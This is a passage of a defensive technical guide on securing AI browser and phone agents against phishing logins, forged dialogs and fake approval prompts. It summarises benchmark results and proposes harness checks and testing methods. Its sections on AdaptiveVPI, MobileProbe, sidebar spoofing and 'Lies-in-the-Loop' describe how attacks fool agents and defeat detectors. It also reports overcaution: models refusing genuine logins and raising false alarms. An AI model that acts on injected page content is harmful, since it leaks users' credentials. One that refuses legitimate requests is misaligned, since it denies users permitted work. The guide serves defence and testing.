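| Claude Sonnet 5 | 32.8% | 1.0% | 7.8% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 44.3% | 1.6% | 10.9% | 25.0% |
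| GPT-5-mini | 59.9% | 0.0% | 9.4% | 46.9% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 62.5% | 0.0% | 19.8% | 37.5% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 56.2% | 0.0% | 18.8% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 72.9% | 4.7% | 46.9% | 1.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 76.6% | 15.1% | 68.2% | 22.4% |

Cautious wording reduced leaks for every model, but five of the seven completed fewer genuine logins. Six models also leaked less often when the user claimed to be in a hurry than when the request was neutral.

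Many of the refusals were reasonable. In half of the test, the agents had no official address to compare with the one the user gave, so they couldn't reliably verify the site, and a cautious user had told them to stop if they couldn't. About 94% of GPT-5-mini's failures to complete a genuine login came from that half.

Giving the model the official domain and telling it to compare that with the page's domain helped much more than a general reminder to be safe. GPT-5-mini's leak rate fell from 71.9% to 22.4%, and its failures on genuine logins fell from 25.0% to 1.6%. Claude Sonnet 5 still leaked in 12.5% of phishing cases, or one in eight. One of the eight kinds of fault was the correct domain over an unencrypted connection, and across the whole test every model leaked in more than 80% of those cases. The instruction mentioned only the domain, so a model could follow it and still send the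 password over a connection that others could read. A check written in code should compare the whole origin, including the scheme.

In a second test, the user asked the agent only to sort an inbox. Claude Opus 4.8 leaked in 1.8% of phishing cases but submitted nothing in 88.3% of genuine cases. The user hadn't asked it to sign in anywhere, so leaving a genuine request for the user to handle may have been the right choice.

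Ahmed and colleagues also tested whether an agent could avoid a phishing link and complete the login at the real site. GPT-5-mini did best, but succeeded in only 27.7% of cases. It succeeded in 38.1% of cases when the account record contained the full sign-in address, and 17.3% when it had to find the domain in an earlier email. Claude Opus 4.8 never leaked and never completed the login, but it usually alerted the user. A harness could avoid much of this difficulty by opening the saved address itself whenever a task needs a login.

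### Credentials tied to an origin

A password manager stores each login with the site it belongs to. Chromium Blog's *Security in Depth* (2008) already listed protection from phishing pages as one of the two main benefits of password managers, alongside making it easier to use complex passwords. For an agent, the harness can apply the same rule to any stored value v, such as a password or passport number:

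fill v only if origin(field) ∈ sites(v) ∧ v ∈ task

Here sites(v) is the set of origins that may receive the value, and "task" is the set of values the user has allowed for this task. The origin is the one belonging to the document that contains the field, which may be an embedded frame. None of these inputs comes from the screenshot, so a pixel-perfect copy of the airline's login page at another address receives no values.

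The rule should cover more than passwords. In *CredLeakBench*, agents that had submitted a login often then filled in a second page with fields for identity or financial details. A model with access to the user's passport number can type it into any field.

Passkeys replace the password with a pair of cryptographic keys. According to OpenAI's help page, the passkey stays on the user's device or a hardware security key, and the user unlocks it with a fingerprint, face scan, PIN or touch. The browser lets a site use only passkeys for its own domain. At sign-in, the device signs a fresh challenge from the site, and the signed response includes the page's origin. A phishing kit that relays logins to Microsoft would get no usable response, because its page has a different origin.

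A passkey also leaves nothing for an agent to read or retype, whereas someone can get around a password manager by copying the password into a fake page. But if a site also accepts passwords, an attacker can ask for the password instead of the passkey.

### Signing in without showing the agent the password

1Password, a password manager, has an integration that fills in logins for Anthropic's Claude. Its documentation describes the following steps.

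1. Claude asks for access to a site and may give a reason. 1Password treats the whole request as an untrusted claim and shows it as plain text.
2. The user sees a prompt from the 1Password desktop app and approves the login, chooses another or refuses.
3. Claude stops reading the page. 1Password's browser extension fills in the login, but only if the page matches a site saved with it.
4. The extension submits the form and tells Claude whether it worked. If submission fails, it clears the fields before Claude looks at the page again.

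While Claude controls a tab, the extension removes its own suggestions and notifications from the page so the agent can't use them to reach a login the user hasn't approved. Approved logins expire when the session ends or after nine hours, whichever comes first.

According to 1Password's set-up guide, the integration currently requires a Mac and doesn't support passkeys. The guide also advises users to check the saved address if 1Password doesn't suggest the right login, and to update it if it doesn't match the sign-in page. This advice could weaken the protection, because on a phishing page the missing suggestion is the warning, and changing the saved address to match authorises the attacker's site.

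1Password has a similar service, still in early access, for developers who run their own agents. It fills in logins in the agent's browser after the user approves. In Chrome, the agent must get the user's confirmation before it signs in with Google Password Manager, and Parker says the model has no direct access to the stored passwords.

OpenAI instead has users log in themselves. According to its documentation, ChatGPT agent pauses at a login and asks the user to take over the browser. It captures no screenshots until the user returns control.

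On 25 August 2026, OpenAI added a sign-in form to ChatGPT Work's cloud browser, which runs on a remote computer. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in* quotes OpenAI's statement that the username and password go directly to the remote browser, and reports that the model doesn't see them. A separate model checks the destination for signs of phishing before the form appears, a step that MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature* also describes. The user can inspect the address and a preview of the form.

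This keeps the password out of the agent's model, but the decision about the site still depends partly on another model's judgement and on the user's attention. In experiments, people have done badly at checking addresses, so comparing the origin in code before showing the form would be safer.

All these accounts come from the companies that make the products or from reports based on their documentation. None gives a measured attack success rate.

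### What a correct origin leaves open

Matching the origin doesn't help if an attacker controls a page on the right site. 1Password warns that any script running on a page can read a password once the extension has filled it in, so a script planted on the airline's page could steal the login. 1Password's page on browser autofill also warns about malicious subdomains and clickjacking, which could trick a user into filling in a matching login.

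The harness can reduce this risk by going to a saved login page instead of filling in a password wherever a form appears. It can also refuse logins in embedded frames unless the user has approved them. Passkeys limit the damage further, because a script that captures one response can't reuse it to sign in later. But none of this stops a script from misusing the account while the user is signed in.

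The agent can also misuse the account, because a successful login gives it the user's authority on that site until the session ends. Notebookcheck points out that ChatGPT Work's cloud browser keeps the session for later tasks, and that someone who stole the session cookie could enter the account without the password or a second factor. Users can clear the data for one site or for all sites. A harness could do this automatically after each task, though that would require more logins.

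If the user is already signed in to Google, the page that follows a "Sign in with Google" button may contain only a request to give another company access to the account. Even if that page is genuine, approving the request can give an attacker access to the user's email. The harness should treat this step as an approval and show the user which company is requesting access and what it would receive.

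### Setting permissions before the session

For permission prompts, the harness can make the decision before the agent sees a page. Let G be the set of origin and permission pairs that the task needs. When a site with origin o requests permission p, the browser should respond without a prompt:

grant if (o, p) ∈ G  
deny otherwise

For the flight booking, G can be empty. If the user wants the nearest branch of a shop, G might contain the shop's origin and the location permission. Playwright can supply a fixed location, such as the centre of the user's city, so the shop never receives the user's actual location.

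With these settings in place, the agent never has a good reason to press "Allow". If a permission prompt appears anyway, the harness can refuse it by command or stop and pass it to the user, so the model doesn't have to decide whether the prompt looks genuine.

A developer could set this up as follows.

1. Start each task with a new browser profile and deny every permission the browser lets the harness control, such as location, camera, microphone, notifications and clipboard access.
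2. Work out G from the user's request before the agent reads any web content. Ask the user about anything the request doesn't make clear.
3. Grant only those permissions, each to a single origin, and remove them when the task ends.
4. Test the settings on a page that requests every permission, and repeat the test after browser updates.

Phones need similar settings for each app. On Android, a device management app can grant or deny individual permissions and tell the system to refuse later requests automatically. On an emulator or test phone, developers can change permissions from the command line. The agent should not be able to grant any app permission to draw over other apps or use the accessibility service, because Cloak and Dagger showed how much control an app gains when it has both.

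The harness must also keep the agent out of the phone's Settings app and the browser's settings pages. Otherwise, an app that has lost a permission could show instructions for turning it back on, and the agent might follow them.

Setting permissions in advance has drawbacks. A site with permission to use the camera can use it without another prompt until the harness removes the permission. If G leaves out something a task needs, the site may not work, and the agent has to ask the user. This is a false rejection, but it is usually a less serious error than letting a page choose its own permissions.

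Vendors apply a similar idea to whole sites. By default, ChatGPT Work's cloud browser asks before opening each new site, according to Notebookcheck. Users can instead let ChatGPT check addresses and ask only when one looks unsafe, or allow every site, which OpenAI advises against. Even on an approved site, the user has to confirm each booking or payment.

### Forged assistants and approval dialogs

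Passing a decision to the user works only if the user sees an accurate description of it. A malicious browser extension can interfere with this by imitating the assistant. SquareX's *AI Sidebar Spoofing* demonstrates the attack on Comet, Perplexity's browser. The extension uses a script in web pages to draw a copy of Comet's assistant panel, and the user types questions into the copy.

In examples from SquareX, a browser security company, the fake assistant directs the user to a phishing copy of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, recommends a file-sharing site that gains access to the user's Gmail and Google Drive, or changes an installation command to give the attacker control of the computer. The rest of each answer can be correct.

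SquareX reports that the attack also works on Brave, Edge and Firefox. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that early tests succeeded on Atlas, which OpenAI has since discontinued (OpenAI, *ChatGPT Atlas retirement*). The extension needs only permissions that many ordinary extensions have, so reviewing permissions is unlikely to expose it (TechRadar, *OpenAI's shiny new Atlas browser might have some serious security shortcomings*). SquareX sells protection against such extensions, and its demonstration doesn't measure how many people would fall for the fake panel.

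The same method could draw a forged approval request, although the demonstration doesn't include one. A fake panel could display a false message that the agent needs a password to continue, or cover a real warning. The simplest precaution is to run the agent in a browser profile without extensions and show approvals somewhere that extensions can't draw.

A genuine approval dialog can also mislead. Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Lies-in-the-Loop” Attack Undermines AI Safety Dialogs* reports that researchers at the security company Checkmarx manipulated the dialogs agents use to ask permission to run commands. The dialogs looked harmless, but approving them ran the attacker's code.

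An approval dialog can mislead the user whenever it relies on a model's description of the action and the model has read something the attacker wrote. When Operator submitted the hidden payment form, for example, any approval request would probably have described the action as opening a blog, and a careful user might well have agreed.

The harness should build the approval dialog from the action it is about to carry out. For a payment, it can show the recipient's origin, the amount and the account, all read from the payment document or the outgoing request. For a command, it should show the exact command in full, with no formatting that could hide part of it. If the dialog includes the model's explanation, the harness should label that text as the model's and keep it separate from these facts.

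### When people stop reading

Even accurate dialogs lose their value when there are too many. People who approve dozens of harmless requests tend to stop reading them, a problem known as confirmation fatigue.

In *The Obvious Invisible Threat*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) gave 39 people and six agents the same kinds of manipulated web pages. In one attack, a privacy policy popped up before the task was complete. It contained hidden instructions for agents and text that claimed to justify collecting unrelated personal data. Of the people, 97.4% consented to the malicious policies. This suggests that people give little scrutiny to a consent box in the middle of a task, though the participants were doing the tasks themselves rather than supervising an agent, and the study did not test how their attention changed over many prompts.

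Asking for approval less often can make each request more useful. If an agent asks 40 times a day and one request in 2,000 is malicious, the user would see a malicious request about once every 50 days. If the harness handles routine actions itself and asks only about logins, payments and similar steps, it might ask twice a day. If the malicious request is still among these, it is one of 100 requests over those 50 days rather than one of 2,000.

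1Password requires a new approval for each request, which limits what a misled agent can obtain. But its prompt preselects a matching login, so approving takes little thought. Chrome uses a fixed list for some decisions. Parker says the agent always asks before it visits certain sites, such as those for banking or medical records. For purchases and messages, the agent "will try to pause", so a confirmation there may depend on the system recognising that the action is sensitive.

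The harness can also refuse unusual requests by default. If a payment exceeds the user's limit or goes to a new recipient, the harness could stop the task and explain the problem instead of showing another "Allow" button.

### Approving on a separate display

An approval is harder to forge if it appears on a display that neither web pages nor the agent can control. Google introduced a version of this, called Android Protected Confirmation, with Android 9 in 2018. An app supplies a short message, and protected software outside the main Android system shows it on the screen. The user approves by pressing a physical button. The phone then signs the message with a protected key, so a server, such as a bank's, can verify what the user approved.

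This would help even if malicious software controlled the rest of the phone, because that software couldn't press the button or change the message after the user saw it. But phone makers could choose whether to support the feature, and apps have to check for it on each device. A developer should confirm that it is still available on the intended phones and have a fallback.

A second device can provide some of the same protection. If the agent works on a computer, the harness's service can send approval requests to an app on the user's phone. A page or extension on the computer can't draw on the phone's screen, and the agent can't press the phone's buttons unless it has access to the phone.

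The approval should apply to only one action. If m is the message the user approved and a is the action the harness is about to perform, the service that carries out the action should require:

valid signature on m ∧ m = describe(a) ∧ m has not been used before

The function "describe" is fixed code that turns an action into text such as "Pay $500 to airline.example". The message also needs a unique number and an expiry time, so nobody can reuse an old approval. If the price rises to $700 after the user approves, the description changes and the payment stops.

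The service must run where malicious software can't bypass the check. The user still has to read the message, because even a perfect display can't stop someone from approving a bad payment.

The table assigns each decision to a component that can make it without judging whether something on the screen looks real.

| Element | Deciding component | Evidence required | Action on failure |
|---|---|---|---|
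| Password form | Password manager | The field's full origin matches the saved login, and the task allows the account | Fill in nothing; open the saved login page or ask the user |
| Passkey request | Browser and the user's device | The site's domain matches the passkey, and the user unlocks it | Sign nothing; don't fall back to a password on that page |
| Field for other personal data | Harness | The field's origin and the task both allow that value | Leave the field empty and ask the user |
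| Request for access to another account | User | The account provider's real origin, the company asking and the access it wants | Refuse |
| Browser permission prompt | Browser settings made in advance | The origin and permission were approved before the session | Deny by command, or stop and ask the user |
| Phone permission prompt | Operating system or device policy | The app and permission were approved before the session | Deny, and keep the agent out of Settings |
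| Elevation prompt | User | The operating system's own prompt, for a program the user asked for | Pause the agent and grant nothing |
| Payment or message | User, on a separate display | A recipient, amount or text taken from the action itself | Don't send |
| Dialog of unknown origin that asks for a secret | Harness | A confirmed source and a need for the secret in this task | Enter nothing and tell the user |

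## Testing whether an agent can tell real from fake

An agent that dismisses every dialog gets a perfect score on a test that contains only fakes, so a useful test has to include genuine elements too.

*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* shows how misleading a test can be if it leaves out harmless pop-ups. The researchers retrained a detector called WARD-2B on the attack pages of their benchmark, AdaptiveVPI. Attacks on a screenshot-only agent succeeded in 91.5% of runs before the retraining and in none afterwards. But the retraining also made the detector raise more false alarms on harmless versions of the pop-ups, which showed a legitimate notice in place of the attacker's text. The false alarm rate rose from 1.1% to 38.9% for the screenshot-only agent, and from 1.1% to 76.7% for an agent that also received page elements. The detector also seems to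 have faced the same attack pages in training and testing, so its perfect score against attacks is weak evidence of protection.

### Matched pairs

A better test shows the agent a genuine element and a fake twin at the same step of the same task, with the same wording and position. It should also vary whether the task needs the element, because an agent should refuse some genuine requests. Suppose the user wants to find the nearest branch of a shop, which requires access to the user's location but not the camera. The correct responses are:

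| | Location request | Camera request |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine browser prompt | Grant it | Refuse it |
| Copy drawn by the page | Don't act on it | Don't act on it |

An agent that refuses every request gets only the genuine location request wrong. An agent that considers only the task also grants the fake location request, and one that considers only the source also grants the genuine camera request. Testers should report each case separately, because an agent that refuses everything would still average 75%.

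A developer could run the test as follows.

1. Set up each task with dummy accounts, and run it without a dialog to confirm that the agent can complete it.
2. Make the real browser or operating system show the genuine element, then build a fake that matches its screenshot.
3. Turn off the harness's source checks and give the model only the screenshots. If the twins are identical, it should accept both equally often. A clear difference means that something visible still separates them.
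4. Turn the checks back on. Run every version several times in random order, starting from the same saved state.
5. Repeat the test for each type of capture the agent uses and each attacker it might face, such as an advertiser, a site's owner or another program on the computer.
6. Let the attacker revise the fakes after seeing how the defence responds, then measure the revised fakes in new runs.

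A screenshot of only the web page can't show a genuine browser prompt. If a test uses such screenshots and pairs each fake prompt with a genuine one, the agent has to receive the genuine one as a report from the browser.

Hu, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *DIBench*, used a similar pairing to test how phone agents choose between products, hotels and other options. They built 1,000 clean cases and 36,672 altered ones, and by default ran each case ten times. Every altered run had a clean counterpart with the same instruction, history and random seed. An attack counted only if:

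altered run chose the attacker's option ∧ clean run did not

Hu and colleagues paired clean screens with altered ones, which avoids blaming the attack for a choice the agent would have made anyway. In the commercial apps, the alterations raised the share of runs in which the agent made a choice from 42.0% to 72.4%, while 45.8% of attacks succeeded. Someone who measured only completion would have thought the agent had improved. However, the study did not pair genuine elements with fakes.

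### What counts as success

The paired test has two main error rates:

wrongful acceptance = fakes the agent acted on / fakes it encountered  
false rejection = needed genuine elements it failed to use / needed genuine elements it encountered

Testers should separately count how often the agent asks the user to decide. Otherwise, an agent that always asks could appear to make no errors.

They also have to decide what "acted on" means. *Mobile Probe* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which tested phone agents, used one definition for fake dialogs and another for malicious text. The table compares these with the definitions in two other benchmarks.

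| Test | What counts as a successful attack | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| *MMA-SafetyBench*, interface tasks | The model predicts coordinates inside the target | Whether a real click would have any effect |
| Jin and colleagues, fake dialogs | The agent clicks Accept on a running phone | Whether the click leads to harm |
| Jin and colleagues, malicious text | Usually a changed state, such as a sent message | Whether a model judged the less clear cases correctly |
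| AdaptiveVPI | The agent types on a fake login page, or the attacker's server receives a consent or file request | Whether the agent typed a real password or finished the download |

Counting attempts rather than successes can greatly change the result. AdaptiveVPI also ran pop-ups from an older benchmark, VPI-Bench, against an undefended agent that received page elements. The agent tried to follow the attacker's instructions in 98.8% of 171 runs but achieved the attacker's goal in only 35.1%. It succeeded in 59 of the 63 runs that required only a file upload, but in only 1 of the 108 that also required deleting or editing a file. The low overall success rate therefore reflects a lack of skill rather than caution, and a more capable agent might do more harm.

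A defence's failure rate can also depend on how failure is measured. With a detector called SnapGuard, the screenshot-only agent reached the attacker's second page in 76.7% of the runs that had one, but never interacted with it. Across all runs, 24.3% of attacks still succeeded, because some needed only one click to start a download.

The harness can also affect the score. *cua-speedrun* (2026), a benchmark of agents' speed, includes a test program that records the clicks and keystrokes it receives and checks their effect. This lets testers distinguish a model's wrong choice from a harness's failure to carry out a correct one. A security test needs the same records, since an attack that fails because the harness misplaced a click provides little evidence about the agent's judgement.

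Testers should record the target the model chose, the element that received the click, and what changed afterwards. Checking what changed also helps them detect a fake dialog whose Reject button does the same thing as its Accept button.

### Attackers who know the defence

The pop-ups in AdaptiveVPI look like ordinary requests for visitors to prove they are human, sign in or allow notifications. Their buttons lead to a download, a fake login page or a page requesting permission, but the screenshot doesn't show the destination. Combining ten websites, six pop-ups and three destinations gives 180 pages for each type of agent.

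The researchers tested fixed versions of the pages, then versions adapted to each defence. The adaptive attacker knew how the defence worked but had no access to its model weights. A model rewrote the pop-up and adjusted the page's background, using feedback from up to ten attempts. The researchers then ran the chosen page three more times, for 540 runs per defence.

| Defence | Screenshot only: fixed → adapted | With page elements: fixed → adapted |
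|---|---|---|
| SnapGuard, which looks for signs of an attack in the screenshot | 24.3% → 78.3% | 15.9% → 80.6% |
| DeAction, which compares each action with the user's task | 60.9% → 88.3% | 70.4% → 74.1% |
| Examples of cautious reasoning in the model's instructions | 36.9% → 69.8% | 90.9% → 95.2% |
| Average of all defences tested | 78.2% → 91.9% | 81.4% → 92.0% |

The table shows the share of runs in which the attack succeeded. Most of the other defences had little effect even on the fixed pages, so adaptation made the most difference where a defence had initially seemed to work. SnapGuard's early success was partly accidental, because nearly all its alarms came from a check on image complexity that plain borders around some of the screenshots happened to trigger.

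Giving the agent a list of page elements brought no overall advantage. The list contained each element's number, role and label, which don't reveal where a button leads. The comparison with the screenshot-only agent isn't exact, because the two agents saw pages with different dimensions and login layouts. DeAction did best against adapted attacks on the agent with page elements, but it also raised false alarms in 43 of 60 runs on harmless pages, compared with 5 of 60 when the agent had only screenshots.

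All these results come from Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model. Pages that had fooled it usually fooled two other models too, with average attack success rates of 84% to 95%. For most defences, the researchers replayed recorded runs and stopped at the first alarm, so the test doesn't show whether a protected agent could finish its task. The harmless pop-ups are the closest thing to genuine twins, but their text differed from that of the attacks, and none was a real browser or system prompt.

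### Phone agents that never meet the fake

An agent can also appear safe because it took a route that missed the attack. Jin and colleagues address this problem with MobileProbe, which records how an agent normally performs a task and places the attack on a screen along that route. Their benchmark has 83 attacks across 12 Android apps. In 39 of them, a modified app shows a fake dialog, and in the other 44 the attacker plants text in content such as emails or product reviews.

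| Measure | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini with a separate model for locating controls | GUI-Owl-1.5-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never met the attack, location chosen by an expert | 13.3% | 12.0% | 22.9% |
| Never met the attack, location chosen by MobileProbe | 4.8% | 3.6% | 6.0% |
| Accepted a fake dialog based on an existing template | 2.6% | 5.1% | 27.4% |
| Accepted a fake dialog after MobileProbe's search | 88.9% | 95.7% | 92.3% |

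The first two rows cover all 83 attacks. If an agent never encounters 22.9% of attacks and accepts half of those it does encounter, counting the rest as safe gives an attack success rate of 38.6% instead of 50%. The error rates above therefore count only elements the agent encountered.

With the template dialogs alone, Gemini would have looked almost immune. However, MobileProbe can try up to 15 times per task and stops when an attack works. The last row therefore seems to show how often the attacker succeeds within 15 tries, not how often a single dialog works. If each try had an independent 15% chance, at least one of the 15 tries would succeed about 91% of the time. Repeated tries don't fully explain MobileProbe's higher success rate, because another search method with the same limit succeeded less often on all three agents, at 59.8% to 83.8%.

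Completing the user's task did not show that the agent had resisted an attack. On tasks Gemini could do without an attack, it still finished the user's task in 68.1% of cases where an attack succeeded, excluding attacks meant to stop the task. All 39 dialogs in the benchmark are fake, and none has a genuine version to compare it with.

### Ordinary interruptions

Agents can fail when a dialog appears, even if nobody is trying to deceive them. In *RealGUINoise*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared seven agents on clean and disrupted versions of 207 tasks, 172 on the web and 35 on phones. The 42 kinds of disruption included cookie banners, small text, slow loading and incoming calls. Each agent had three attempts at each version of a task, with up to ten steps per attempt, and passed if any attempt succeeded.

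Every agent completed fewer tasks with the disruptions, with relative drops ranging from 13.8% to 78.6%. Two phone agents each completed 14 of 35 clean tasks, but with disruptions one completed nine and the other three. Counting a task as passed if any of three attempts succeeds makes agents look more reliable than they are, since an agent with a one-in-three chance of success per attempt would pass about 70% of the time.

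The disruptions also led to unsafe actions. The share of runs without an unsafe action fell from 98.6% to 78.6% for Claude's computer-use agent, and from 100% to 54.3% for the weaker phone agent. A model scored the runs, and its safety judgements agreed with people's in 97% of a sample. Some of the disruptions are deceptive, such as fake search bars and transparent frames that intercept clicks, although Wu and colleagues describe the disruptions as non-adversarial. The lower safety scores therefore don't come only from harmless interruptions.

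*RealGUINoise* doesn't have matching genuine and fake versions either, but its clean runs show why the paired test should include a version without a dialog. If an agent does equally badly with genuine and fake dialogs, the clean version shows whether interruptions are the problem or the agent can't do the task even without them.

None of these benchmarks tests agents on both genuine system or browser prompts and matching fakes. The login test by Ahmed and colleagues had both genuine and phishing cases, but its agents read text instead of screenshots.

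### What 100 trials can show

Suppose an agent encounters 100 fakes and accepts none. If its true error rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05  
p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 2.95%

If an agent makes no errors in a test, the 95% upper limit on its error rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials. After 100 trials, the limit is 2.95%. An error rate that high would still be serious for an agent that meets many fakes, because it would have about a 78% chance of accepting at least one of 50. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 trials without an error.

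Repeating a fake provides less evidence than testing a new one. If the 100 trials consist of ten fakes shown ten times each, and the agent always responds to a given fake the same way, there are only ten independent results, and the upper bound is about 26%. The bound also applies only to fakes like those in the test, since a new attacker may find a different weakness.

### When most dialogs are genuine

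In ordinary use, fakes may be rare, so an agent with even a low false rejection rate can reject more genuine elements than fake ones. Suppose an agent encounters 1,000 dialogs that appear necessary for its tasks, and 10 are fake. The table shows the results at different error rates.

| Fakes accepted | Genuine dialogs rejected | Fakes among rejections | Genuine dialogs among rejections | Genuine share of rejections |
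|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 9 | About 10 | 52% |
| 10% | 10% | 9 | 99 | 92% |
| 0% | 38.9% | 10 | About 385 | 97% |
| 0% | 100% | 10 | 990 | 99% |

The third row uses the retrained detector's screenshot-only results, and the last row shows the agent that rejects everything. In the second row, the agent makes the right decision 90% of the time for both kinds of dialog, but 99 of its 108 rejections are wrong.

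A test with equal numbers of genuine and fake dialogs would hide this. With 500 of each, the agent in the second row would reject 450 fakes and 50 genuine dialogs, so only 10% of its rejections would be wrong. Equal numbers are still useful for measuring the two error rates, but a developer should then apply those rates to the mix of dialogs the agent will probably meet in use.

### Evidence to ask for before approving an agent

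A reviewer should ask for:

- the exact model, harness, standing instructions, capture method and operating system used in the test;
- the attackers the test covered, with results for each;
- screenshots of every genuine element beside its fake twin, and acceptance rates with the source checks turned off;
- counts for all four combinations of genuine or fake and needed or unneeded, plus the number of decisions handed to the user;
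- the number of fakes the agent encountered, and how many were distinct;
- logs of the model's intended target, the element that received the click, and the resulting change;
- what the adaptive attacker knew, how many tries it had, and how often its final fakes worked in new runs;
- 95% upper bounds for both error rates, and the number of genuine dialogs the agent would reject in normal use;
- task completion with and without the defence, since masking in particular can greatly reduce it; and
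- a repeat of the test after any change to the model, harness, browser or operating system.
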